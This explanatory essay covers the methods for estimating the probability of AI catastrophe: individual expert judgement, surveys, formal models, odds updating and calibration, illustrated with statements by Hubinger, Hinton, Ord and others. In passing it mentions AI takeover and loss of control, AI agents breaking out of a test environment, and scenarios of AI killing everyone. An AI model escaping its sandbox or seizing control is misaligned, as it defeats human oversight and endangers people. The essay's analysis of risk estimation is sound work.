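# Individual expert judgement and formal models as ways to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe

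## Individual judgement among the methods for estimating AI catastrophe

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) often estimate the chance that it will cause a catastrophe, which can mean anything from mass death to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many of these estimates are personal judgements. On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on getting AI systems to act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on the social network X that AI could kill all humans, and added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." CBS News (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* that a colleague of his had resigned the day before, accusing Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of acting irresponsibly.

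Hubinger's 10% estimate was for a specific outcome, the death of everyone, by a specific deadline. He also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, an AI smarter than the smartest humans, but he did not explain why he chose 10% rather than 3% or 40%. The estimate was his own and not the company's, as the Financial Express (2026) pointed out in *AI could kill all humans*. He later called the risk from today's models low.

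An individual expert judgement is a probability that one informed person states from their own reading of the evidence, without a model that determines the result. People informally call this figure P(doom). How far it should be relied on depends partly on what "probability" means here and partly on what alternatives are available.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

In *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) define a frequency probability as the limit of an event's frequency over repeated trials. For example, the share of sixes from a fair die settles near one in six after enough rolls.

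A subjective probability is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan used "probability" in this sense in 1847, and in the twentieth century Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti tied it to betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the standard analysis: your degree of belief in an event is *p* if *p* is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives 10% to human extinction within a decade should therefore think 10 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it happens. Nobody would be left to collect on that bet. One way around this is to ask only what price the person considers fair, whether or not they would ever place the bet.

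Under the betting analysis, degrees of belief must also obey the rules of probability, unlike a set of arbitrary numbers. Suppose a person gives a 10% chance to extinction by an AI that escapes control, 5% to extinction by deliberate misuse of AI, and 12% to one or the other, and treats the two as mutually exclusive. A bettor can sell this person the two separate tickets for 15 pence, buy the combined ticket from them for 12, and keep 3 pence whatever happens. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and a person whose numbers obey these rules is safe from it. But someone who says 10% and someone who says 0.1% can both be coherent in this sense, so coherence cannot show whose estimate is closer to the truth.

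In Bayesian reasoning, a person starts with a prior, the probability they hold before looking at a piece of evidence, and revises it by Bayes' theorem. In most of science the choice of prior matters little, because evidence accumulates and outweighs it. For existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, evidence is sparse, and Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020, reissued 2024) point out in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* that priors then carry disproportionate weight. For example, if a finding is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, a person with a prior of 1% should move to about 2% and a person with a prior of 20% to about 33%, so their estimates remain far apart even though both have updated correctly.

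A single percentage can also combine uncertainty due to chance with uncertainty due to ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), written by Andrew Lohn for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, but don't know what is on the other three. Each roll is random, but because you don't know the hidden sides, the chance of a star could be anything from one in six to four in six. Imagining rolls will not narrow that range. Estimates of AI catastrophe involve a good deal of uncertainty due to ignorance.

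A frequency cannot replace a degree of belief in estimating the risk of human extinction, because human extinction has never happened. The historical record is a poor guide even to some lesser disasters. Beard and colleagues give the example of an asteroid strike with a true probability of 0.004 a year. The chance that a century passes without one is 0.996^100, or about 67%, so an observer with a hundred years of data would most likely have counted zero strikes and might conclude that there was no danger. Past survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because any event that had wiped out humanity, or prevented it from arising, would have left no one to record it. Risk researchers call this the anthropic shadow.

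Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe three ways a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic: by induction from a reference class of similar past cases, by deduction from premises that both sides accept, or by subjective probability. They hold that AI extinction has no reference class, which rules out induction. That leaves a stated degree of belief, or a model that builds an estimate from parts about which someone has data or an opinion.

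### The neighbouring methods

Individual judgement is easy to confuse with methods that use it as an input. In an averaged survey, many experts answer the same question separately, and their answers are combined into a summary figure, usually the median. In structured elicitation, several experts follow a fixed procedure, typically making private estimates, exchanging reasons and then having a chance to revise. In a prediction market, people trade on an outcome, and the price serves as the group's probability. A formal model uses explicit variables and rules to calculate a probability from stated inputs, so anyone can recompute it.

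Survey respondents still make individual judgements, and averaging those judgements has drawbacks as well as benefits. Beard and colleagues note that a panel's medians can be inconsistent with each other. For example, three experts might each estimate the chance that someone builds a superintelligence and the chance that, once built, it causes human extinction. The first says 90% and 10%, the second 50% and 50%, and the third 10% and 90%. Multiplying each expert's two estimates gives extinction probabilities of 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. But the median answers to the two separate questions are both 50%, which multiply to 25%, so the panel's medians are inconsistent even though each expert's estimates are consistent.

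Structured elicitation can change what an individual believes, which a survey does not try to do. When David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed whether one could ever happen. He pressed them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible and had them work through the properties that such a disease would need. Beard and colleagues report that by the end only one expert still called it impossible, and that expert now argued that public health measures would always be enough to stop it. The experts knew much the same things before and after the exercise, but simply asking them for a number would have missed most of that knowledge.

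### How Beard, Rowe and Fox rate the methods

The fullest comparison of these methods is the one by Beard and colleagues, who reviewed published probabilities for thirteen kinds of hazard, AI among them, and sorted the methods behind them into ten types. It had a forerunner in Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, who concluded that none of the extinction estimates then in circulation rested on a rigorous method. Beard and colleagues assess each type on four criteria:

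- Rigour, or how well the method uses limited evidence. Can it draw on a broad range of information and expertise? Does it have a suitable way of turning them into a final judgement? How easily can it take in new information or combine several judgements?
- Handling of uncertainty. Does the method let people say how confident they are, does it tend to ignore or compound sources of doubt along the way, and does it help them to notice and overcome bias?
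- Accessibility to individuals and small research groups, which depends on the time needed, the expertise that a lead researcher must have, and any other barriers.
- Utility for policy and communication. Here they ask whether scientists and others find the results credible, whether the numbers are useful, and whether the exercise yields any insight into managing the risk.

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods* uses a four-point scale of Very Low, Low, Medium and High, and some ratings fall between two points. An asterisk marks a rating given with less confidence. The paper does not treat the criteria as equally important, since the weight of each depends on what the estimate is for. Six of the ten rows in its table bear most directly on the contrast between opinion and models.

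| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility | Hazards it had served for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual opinion | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low | Existential risk in general, climate, asteroids, nuclear war |
| Toy models and extrapolation from data | Low | Low | High | Low | Volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, space, particle physics, asteroids |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* | Nuclear war, AI |
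| Bayesian networks | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium* | None |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very Low | High | Pandemics, climate, asteroids |
| Enhanced solicitation (structured elicitation) | High/Medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* | Pandemics, nuclear war, existential risk in general |

Here, a toy model is a simple calculation from historical data, such as multiplying two or three probabilities. Fault trees trace a failure back to its causes, while Bayesian networks link variables whose probabilities depend on one another. Adapted large-scale models are existing scientific models, such as those of the climate or influenza, that researchers have repurposed to study extreme outcomes. Averaged surveys, which are not in the table above, are rated Medium for rigour and Low for uncertainty, only modestly better than a single opinion. Baum (2020), in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability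 of Existential Catastrophe*, observed that methods rated well on the other criteria tend to be rated poorly on accessibility.

Individual opinion gets its Low/Medium for rigour because so much depends on who is judging and whether they explain their reasoning. Some published estimates come with hardly any explanation. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that the odds of present civilisation surviving the century were no better than fifty-fifty, and Beard and colleagues place him among those who gave a figure without clear reasoning. Other writers present a great deal of evidence but no method for deriving their probability from it. More orderly procedures exist, such as splitting the risk into separate threats and judging each one. Beard and colleagues could not find a good use of any of these procedures in the existential risk literature. They call this disappointing, because the procedures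 would take very little effort and might even make the final judgement easier.

Individual judgement scores Very Low for uncertainty, the worst mark on the scale. A few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, but few people who publish estimates of AI catastrophe risk report any training or say how unsure they are. They tend to give a precise figure surrounded by vague language. Biases such as overconfidence go uncorrected, and attaching a name to the figure makes them worse.

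The paper rates utility Low because such estimates have a narrow focus and poor standing among scientists, though it acknowledges that the press and policymakers often welcome them, particularly from a famous academic. People seem readier to accept the judgement of one known individual than a collective judgement that includes it. Accessibility is High because anyone can make such an estimate. Hubinger's post fits the whole row fairly well. Its estimate is one short sentence that gives a floor of 10% and no upper bound, and Hubinger's position guaranteed it attention.

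### What the ratings mean for AI

Of the 66 sources in the review, 45% (about thirty) relied at least in part on subjective opinion without direct reference to specific models, data or analytical arguments. These included every source on AI. The count covers opinion "of the author or others", which means surveys as well as individual experts. The review's table lists AI under surveys and fault trees, not under individual opinion, so even the formal models of AI risk in that literature relied partly on judgement. The review is several years old, but in 2026 Lohn still finds little empirical evidence on AI catastrophe and allows that experts' subjective assessments may be the best evidence available.

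The review rates individual opinion half a step above toy models for rigour, on the grounds that a clear calculation need not be objective. Two teams used the same toy model to estimate the chance that laboratory work on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic, multiplying the probability of an infection in the laboratory by the probability that it escapes. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. One source of such gaps is the choice of data. Rowe and Beard report the objection that historical infection rates take no account of present safety standards, and they add that the result depends on whether infections are counted per laboratory or per worker. Toy models score higher than individual opinion on uncertainty, since simple statistics can at least supply a range. Only the elaborate models have a large advantage over individual opinion, and none of those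 in the review dealt with AI.

The ratings are themselves expert judgements. Beard and colleagues call their framework informal and note that some evaluators marked certain methods more favourably than others did. They give reasons for each mark but no formula for recomputing it, and nobody has tested whether the methods with high marks produce more accurate probabilities of extinction. Some marks are also partly forecasts. Bayesian networks received High/Medium for rigour and High for uncertainty even though, according to Beard and colleagues, no one had yet used them to study existential risk directly.

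## What the estimate refers to and how an expert arrives at it

Hubinger's estimate included both an outcome and a deadline. Many published estimates of AI catastrophe lack one or the other, and even more leave out their conditions, such as whether governments regulate AI or whether anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of the mental work people do. When any of these is missing, comparing two people's percentages may not show whether they agree.

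### What the percentage covers

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, has given figures of around 10% to 20% for years, but not always for the same outcome or period. In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, the figure is the chance that AIs will take over, with no deadline. Fortune (2026) later reported it as the chance of human extinction within 30 years. In a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he gave 20% for catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years. In September 2026 he gave 10% to 20% for catastrophic harm with no deadline, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, a BBC interviewer asked him the same month about a chance of more than 10% that AI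 kills everyone, potentially within a decade, and he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate".

These claims differ. An AI could take control and leave people alive, and a catastrophic harm could be a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. Extinction is also a catastrophic harm, so catastrophic harm must be at least as likely as extinction. Someone who puts both at 15% therefore gives no chance to a catastrophe that some people survive. Hinton's ranges are wide enough to avoid outright contradiction, but a reader who sees only "10% to 20%" cannot tell which claim he is making.

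Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, as Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The choice of definition can more than double the estimate. In a 2023 post called *My views on "doom"*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave probabilities of about 20% for an AI takeover, about 20% for the death of most or all people, and about 50% for humanity having irreversibly damaged its future in some way. These outcomes overlap, so their probabilities should not be added. Christiano's estimates cover the period up to ten years after someone builds powerful AI, so giving them a calendar date requires a separate forecast of when that happens.

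Conditions matter at least as much. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave 50% in October 2026, on the condition that someone creates a superintelligence. Someone who accepts his figure but thinks there is only a 40% chance of that happening this century should give 20% for a catastrophe this century by that route. Hubinger's estimate has no such condition. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he worries about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. He did not say how likely he thinks superintelligence is to arrive within the decade. If nearly all of his 10% comes by that route and he thinks its arrival is 50% likely, he must put the chance of extinction at 20%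 or more once it arrives. If he thinks its arrival is 90% likely, that chance is only about 11%.

An estimate also depends on what the expert assumes people will do about the risk in the meantime. Beard and colleagues generally take published estimates to assume "business as usual", in which people go on reducing the risk about as much as they did when the expert made the estimate. They suspect that this assumption usually overstates the danger, because it leaves out new technology and new policy. Other experts include the expected response in their estimates. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century, and he meant the figure to allow for people taking the danger seriously and acting on it. His figure would be higher if it assumed business as usual.

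The table below uses each person's latest available statement. Elon Musk's and Roman Yampolskiy's percentages come from Scribner, as does the remark by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Yampolskiy is an AI safety researcher, Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Hinton's row comes from an October 2026 Guardian interview that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026).

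| Person | Stated probability | Outcome | Deadline | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% (September 2026) | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Missing |
| Hinton | 10–20% (October 2026) | Human extinction | Coming decades | Missing |
| Amodei | 25% (September 2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | Missing | Missing |
| Musk | Around 20% | Missing ("doom") | Missing | Missing |
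| LeCun | No figure; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Missing ("doom") | Missing | Missing |
| Yampolskiy | 99.99% | Missing ("doom") | 100 years, in an earlier interview | Missing |
| Kokotajlo | 70–80% (April 2025) | Missing ("doom") | Missing | Missing |
| Ord | 10% (2020, repeated in 2023) | Extinction or permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential | 100 years | Allows for efforts to reduce the risk |

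"Missing" means that the detail is absent from the expert's short statement. The expert may have given it elsewhere, since several of the eight have written at length about what they fear, but the short statement is what people repeat. Only Ord's row is complete, and his estimate is also the oldest.

Where an item is missing, other people supply it. Amodei has elsewhere given a range of 10% to 25%, which Scribner attaches to "a catastrophic outcome" and International Business Times to "civilizational catastrophe". LeCun's remark ranks the risk from AI against that of nuclear war, so turning it into a probability would require a figure for nuclear war, which he did not offer. Christiano's most recent warning reverses the usual pattern by giving an outcome and a rough deadline but no number. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him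 on a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

### Converting between deadlines

Two estimates with different deadlines can be put on a common footing if the yearly risk stays constant. Surviving ten years means surviving each of the ten, so a probability *P* over *n* years corresponds to a yearly risk *h*, where

*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*).

For a 10% risk over a decade, this gives 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. For 10% over a century, it gives about 0.105% a year. Extending the same calculation over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 shows how much some similar-sounding statements differ.

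| Statement | Constant yearly risk | Implied risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in a decade | 1.05% | 54% |
| 20% in 20 years | 1.11% | 56% |
| 20% in 30 years | 0.74% | 42% |
| 10% in 30 years | 0.35% | 23% |
| 10% in a century | 0.105% | 7.5% |

So Hubinger and Ord, who both said something like "10%", differ by a factor of ten in yearly risk, and they are also estimating different outcomes. Hinton's implied yearly risk rose by between about 40% and 200% in 2026, even though his headline figure stayed the same or fell. In June, Fortune reported his estimate of extinction within 30 years as 10% to 20%, which is between 0.35% and 0.74% a year. By September he was willing to call 10% within a decade reasonable, which is 1.05% a year. The rise fits his own account in 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a report on the BBC interview, where he says that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away,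 then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less.

The 54% figure depends heavily on the assumption of constant risk, which most of the people in the table would reject. Many of them expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence, and the risk might drop sharply if humanity gets through that period with working controls. If the risk is 10% over the next decade and 1% in each decade after that, the total by 2100 is about 16%. Hubinger's post is compatible with either total because it doesn't cover the years after 2036. The conversion is still useful as a check. Someone who gives 10% for this decade and also 10% for the whole century implies that the rest of the century is almost free of risk, and should be able to explain why.

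A deadline can also make a disagreement look wider than it is. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was a "0 per cent chance" of the world ending, and newspapers contrasted this with Hinton's 10% to 20%. But Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’* shows that Huang was talking about 2030. If the risk is constant, a 10% chance over a decade implies about 4% by the end of 2030, so the two men do disagree. But someone who thought that superintelligence could not arrive before 2031 could accept both statements, and Huang's answer alone does not show what he would say about 2036.

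### From evidence to a number: four procedures

Once the question is clear, the expert has to turn what they know into a percentage. Tonn and Stiefel evaluated several ways of doing this for human extinction in general, and Beard and colleagues describe four that one person can carry out with pen and paper.

The simplest method is a *holistic probability assessment*, in which the expert reads, reflects and names a single figure for the whole risk. The figure can rest on a great deal of knowledge, but nothing connects any particular piece of evidence to it, so a reader who disputes one of the expert's premises cannot work out how much the number should change. Hubinger's post and Hinton's interviews both appear to give estimates of this type.

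Tonn and Stiefel's *whole evidence Bayesian approach* splits the risk into mutually exclusive threats. For each threat the expert estimates the chance that it occurs and the chance that it would then cause extinction, multiplies the two, and adds up the products. Take some invented figures for the coming century:

- People lose control of an advanced AI: 20% likely, and 30% likely to end in extinction if it happens. Contribution 6%.
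- Someone uses AI to make and release an engineered disease: 30% and 5%. Contribution 1.5%.
- AI sets off a war between major powers: 10% and 2%. Contribution 0.2%.

The total is 7.7%. A sceptic who thinks that loss of control would lead to extinction only 10% of the time can replace that one input and get 3.7%, without redoing the rest. However, the threats must not overlap. If an AI that escapes control also releases the disease, the expert has to decide which line the scenario belongs on to avoid counting it twice.

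Some experts do a rougher version of this with steps instead of threats. In an interview about his book, Ord explained his 10% as roughly a 50% chance that something more intelligent than humanity appears this century, times a 20% chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, told Australia's ABC in 2023 that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%. His inputs included a 50% chance of AI with human-level abilities within a decade, and a chance of more than 50% that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Those two inputs multiply to more than 25%, so he must have lowered the figure for some other reason, perhaps because some attacks would fall short of catastrophe. Writing out even two steps makes such a gap visible. Joseph Carlsmith's step-by-step estimate takes this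 approach far enough to count as a simple formal model.

*Evidential reasoning* starts from the evidence rather than the threats. For each piece of evidence, the expert says how much it supports survival and how much it supports extinction, and leaves the remainder uncommitted. Beard and colleagues give the example of evidence that humans adapt well to environmental change. Based on this evidence, an expert might assign 30% to humanity surviving the next thousand years and 10% to humanity not surviving, and leave 60% uncommitted because the evidence has no bearing on, say, weapons. The expert leaves prior opinion out of these assessments so that other people can judge each one separately.

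A combination rule then merges them. Dempster's rule, a well-known example, multiplies every share in one assessment by every share in the other, discards the contradictory pairs (survival from one, extinction from the other) and scales up the rest to total 100%. Suppose the same expert looks at the growing power of weapons and assigns 10% to survival, 30% to extinction and 60% to neither. Combining the two assessments gives 30% for survival, 30% for extinction and 40% uncommitted, so the probability of extinction lies between 30% and 70%. This result is harder to quote than "50%", but it distinguishes conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence, which a single percentage cannot do.

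The last procedure works backwards from *extinction scenarios*. The expert imagines one way humanity could die out and asks how typical it is, both of all possible futures and of those that end in extinction. They repeat this until they think they have covered most of the ways it could happen, and then estimate what share of all futures ends in extinction. This keeps their attention on the outcome. Some AI experts already have scenarios to work from. For example, the mathematicians Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman have published a classification of ways AI might kill everyone, with example scenarios in each class.

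It is hard to know when to stop listing scenarios, though. Hinton told the BBC that an AI could cause chaos just by talking to people, design biological and computer viruses, or launch cyberattacks, and added that there were "countless other ways". The share of imagined futures that end in catastrophe is also not a probability by itself. If eight scenarios out of twenty end in extinction, the probability is 40% only when all twenty are equally likely, and weighting them requires the judgement that the scenarios were supposed to support.

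Tonn and Stiefel recommended combining the methods they had evaluated, which also included Bayesian networks and two more elaborate kinds of modelling. An expert who did this could at least check whether a holistic estimate of 10% is consistent with their estimates for individual threats.

### Updating by odds

The previous section gave an example of Bayes' theorem with one piece of evidence. Experts on AI usually have several arguments to weigh, and for that the theorem is easier to use with odds than with percentages. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Each argument or observation has a *likelihood ratio*: how many times more likely one would be to come across it in a world heading for catastrophe than in a world that is not. A ratio of 1 means that it makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 counts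 against catastrophe. To update, one multiplies:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃.

Suppose an expert starts at odds of 1 to 99, or 1%, and meets three moderately persuasive arguments, with likelihood ratios of 3, 2 and 2. The odds become 12 to 99, and the probability rises to about 11% (12 / (12 + 99)), close to Hubinger's figure. The strongest argument alone would raise it only to about 3%.

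The multiplication is valid only if each argument adds something to the ones before it. Suppose the first is an incident in which AI agents broke out of a test environment, the second is an essay arguing that the goals an AI learns in training will not survive as it becomes more capable, and the third is a book that makes the same argument from the same experiments. If the expert has already taken the essay into account, the book is no more surprising in a safe world than in a dangerous one, so its ratio should be 1. The odds are then 6 to 99, a probability of about 6%. Treating the book as new evidence nearly doubles the estimate, although the expert has learned nothing new. If the book contains some new material and its ratio should be 1.4, the estimate is about 8%.

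An expert can easily count the same argument twice after hearing it in different words from different people at different times. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says that he has been reading up on the risk and finds it hard to separate what he has read from what he worked out while thinking about it. He expects that even his own thoughts have already occurred to many others. Someone in that position who feels that several considerations point towards danger may be counting a single consideration several times.

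Gowers also shows why the ratios need regular revision. He sorts the debate into layers, starting with the objections that occur to anyone at first, then the standard replies, then the replies to those. In a conversation recorded in January 2025, his main argument was that an AI would need wants in order to want to kill everyone, and that it was not clear it would have any. He now counts this among the first-layer arguments that people who have studied the subject answered long ago. An argument that seemed to deserve a ratio of one third may deserve one much closer to 1 after a rebuttal, and a reply may then weaken the rebuttal. Someone who stops at the second layer could end up further from a sensible answer than someone who never read about the subject. Gowers does not argue for any particular position on the risk.

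Writing the update out this way lets others inspect the reasoning, but the expert still has to supply the inputs. No experiment has measured how much more often a sandbox escape happens in worlds that end in catastrophe. If another expert accepts the same prior and the same three independent arguments but thinks each ratio should be 1.5 times as large, the result is 29%. If each ratio is instead divided by 1.5, the result is about 3.5%. Disagreements that would be hard to notice in conversation thus produce an eightfold difference in the final probability.

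### How experts describe their own estimates

Few experts claim to work this systematically. Scribner quotes Hinton telling CNN in August 2026 that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. He had used much the same words before, and he included himself.

He does offer a reason for ruling out the extremes. He argues that nobody has dealt with beings more intelligent than humans, so nobody knows how to estimate the risk, and it would be "very foolish" to assume that it is only 1%. In an earlier broadcast interview, which Fortune reported, he said that nearly all experts could agree on more than 1% and less than 99% for an AI takeover. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took a similar view in 2022. Assuming that someone developed transformative AI very soon, he had little sympathy with anyone who put the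 odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. This is a reasonable argument against confidence, but it doesn't establish a figure of 10%. If nobody knows how to estimate the risk, that is as good a reason to say 30% as 10%, and a sceptic may decline to give a number at all for the same reason.

Huang made a version of this complaint when he said that Hinton's figure rested on neither science nor research and did not become scientific because a scientist had said it. In the Guardian interview, as 凤凰网 reports it, Hinton replied that he was not making a prediction but wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. He said that if you hear a car has a 10% chance of rolling over, you don't get in. Hinton largely accepts Huang's description of where the number comes from, but denies that this makes the warning worthless. The analogy would work just as well with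 5% or 30%. On this account "10%" means "far too high to ignore", and anyone who puts it into a calculation as if it were a measurement assumes more precision than Hinton claims.

Ord treats his figure as an imprecise quantity. He wrote that his estimates were meant to be right to the order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times higher or lower. For AI, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%. The range includes the results of both the sandbox-and-essay calculation above and the version that double-counts the arguments, so by Ord's own standard the difference between 6% and 11% is too small to matter.

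Christiano describes a different kind of imprecision in his 2023 post, where he says that he gives different figures on different days, usually without having learned anything new. A risk might be 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Those figures correspond to odds of 1 to 1, 2 to 1 and 1 to 2. Doubling or halving the odds in the same way around a central estimate of 10% would give a range of about 5% to 18%. He told readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. A single interview records an expert's estimate on one day, and the published number then stays the same for years.

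In *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines each event before he puts odds on it. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. For each set of odds, he gives the basic argument and the arguments for earlier and later dates. He then defines a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, and gives a 50% chance that it comes less than ten years after AGI. This estimate concerns what AI could do and leaves its intent as a separate condition. His definitions make clear what he is estimating, but this last number is still a guess, which he calls a "hand-wavey attempt to multiply some of the others".

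### One's own view and the adjusted view

An expert's estimate may partly reflect other experts' views. Forecasters distinguish an *independent impression*, what a person would conclude from the arguments alone, from an *all-things-considered view*, which also takes account of what other informed people think. In a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, Hinton put his independent impression of the risk above 50%. His better-known figure of 10% to 20% was his estimate after allowing for the views of people who thought the risk smaller.

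An expert has good reason to adjust their estimate if equally well-informed people reach a much lower figure on the same question, because the disagreement is evidence that the expert has made a mistake somewhere. How far to adjust is another judgement. If someone's own impression is 50% and they give equal weight to a survey in which the typical answer is 5%, the plain average is 27.5%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, which many forecasters prefer for small probabilities, gives about 19%. Someone who trusts their own reasoning more than the survey would stay nearer 50%, and the arguments about AI give no basis for deciding how much trust is right.

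Alexander is unusually open about this part of the process. For the timing of AGI he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and within that group he sides with a colleague's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones. He gives three reasons: he agrees with the colleague more often in conversation, he can't entirely follow a multi-step argument in Kokotajlo's case, and he has "cowardly Outside View reasons", meaning he is reluctant to stray too far from what other sensible people believe. He also leaves some probability on very late dates because smart people he disagrees with think they are possible. Of these reasons, only his difficulty following Kokotajlo's argument concerns the content of an argument about AI.

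A reader who must act on a single expert's advice should ask for the expert's all-things-considered view, since it uses more information, but one who plans to combine several experts' estimates should ask for independent impressions, so that the same opinions are not counted more than once. For example, Hinton's 10% to 20% already allows for the views of sceptics, so a reader who mistakes it for his independent impression and lowers it because LeCun disagrees is counting those views twice. Most published estimates, including seven of the eight in the table, are not labelled as either kind. Hinton's is clear only because he once answered the question.

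## Errors in one person's unaided judgement

Splitting a risk into threats or updating by odds helps an expert combine judgements, but each input is still that one person's estimate. Psychologists have studied how people make such estimates for more than half a century, mostly using questions whose answers the researchers already knew, and have repeatedly found the same mistakes. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the first extended attempt to apply this work to global catastrophes in his essay *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*. The experiments he drew on were mostly about everyday quantities and familiar dangers, and many used students. So before assuming that one of these errors affects a forecast of AI catastrophe, one needs to know whether experts make it too and whether it would raise or lower the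 estimate.

### Overconfidence

If you are well calibrated and give ranges for a hundred unknown quantities, each wide enough that you are 98% sure it contains the true value, about two of the true values should fall outside your ranges. In a study Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa published in 1982, 426 of 1,000 fell outside. People asked for "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values still missed 38% of the time. Explaining calibration and giving feedback on an earlier round reduced a later group's misses only from 34% to 19%.

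Experts also give ranges that are too narrow. Yudkowsky's essay cites a 1976 study in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. In three studies by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010), 79 experts in health and ecology did better. Their ranges should have contained the truth 80% of the time and did so 68% of the time.

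The largest body of evidence comes from the expert panels in a database kept by Roger Cooke, a mathematician who developed a method for weighting experts by their performance. Each expert answers a set of calibration questions, often about ten, from their own field, and the organisers know the answers or will soon learn them. For each question the expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. About one true value in ten should therefore fall outside the range. A statistical test then gives the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With ten questions, a well-calibrated expert would miss four or more only about 1.3% of the time.

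Colson and Cooke (2018) reported calibration scores for 320 experts on 33 panels. The score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least that badly by chance. Of these experts, 227 scored below 5%, the usual threshold for rejecting chance as the explanation. Half of the 320 scored below 0.5%, and about a third below 0.01%. Experts usually score this low because the ranges they give are too narrow. The other 93 experts passed, but a reader cannot tell from an expert's reputation which group they belong to.

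Overconfidence makes ranges too narrow and probabilities too extreme. This is a reason to doubt Yampolskiy's 99.99% as much as Huang's zero, but not to move an estimate of 10% in either direction. It does suggest that the range around that estimate should be wider. Ord allowed for an error of a factor of three either way, and if he resembles most of Cooke's experts, even that range is too narrow. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI risk modelers get their inputs from experts through a structured procedure that includes calibration.

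Trying hard to avoid overconfidence can also produce a large error. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, calls this humility bias and illustrates it with a hypothetical friend, Ed, who has to estimate the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about supervolcanoes. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high.

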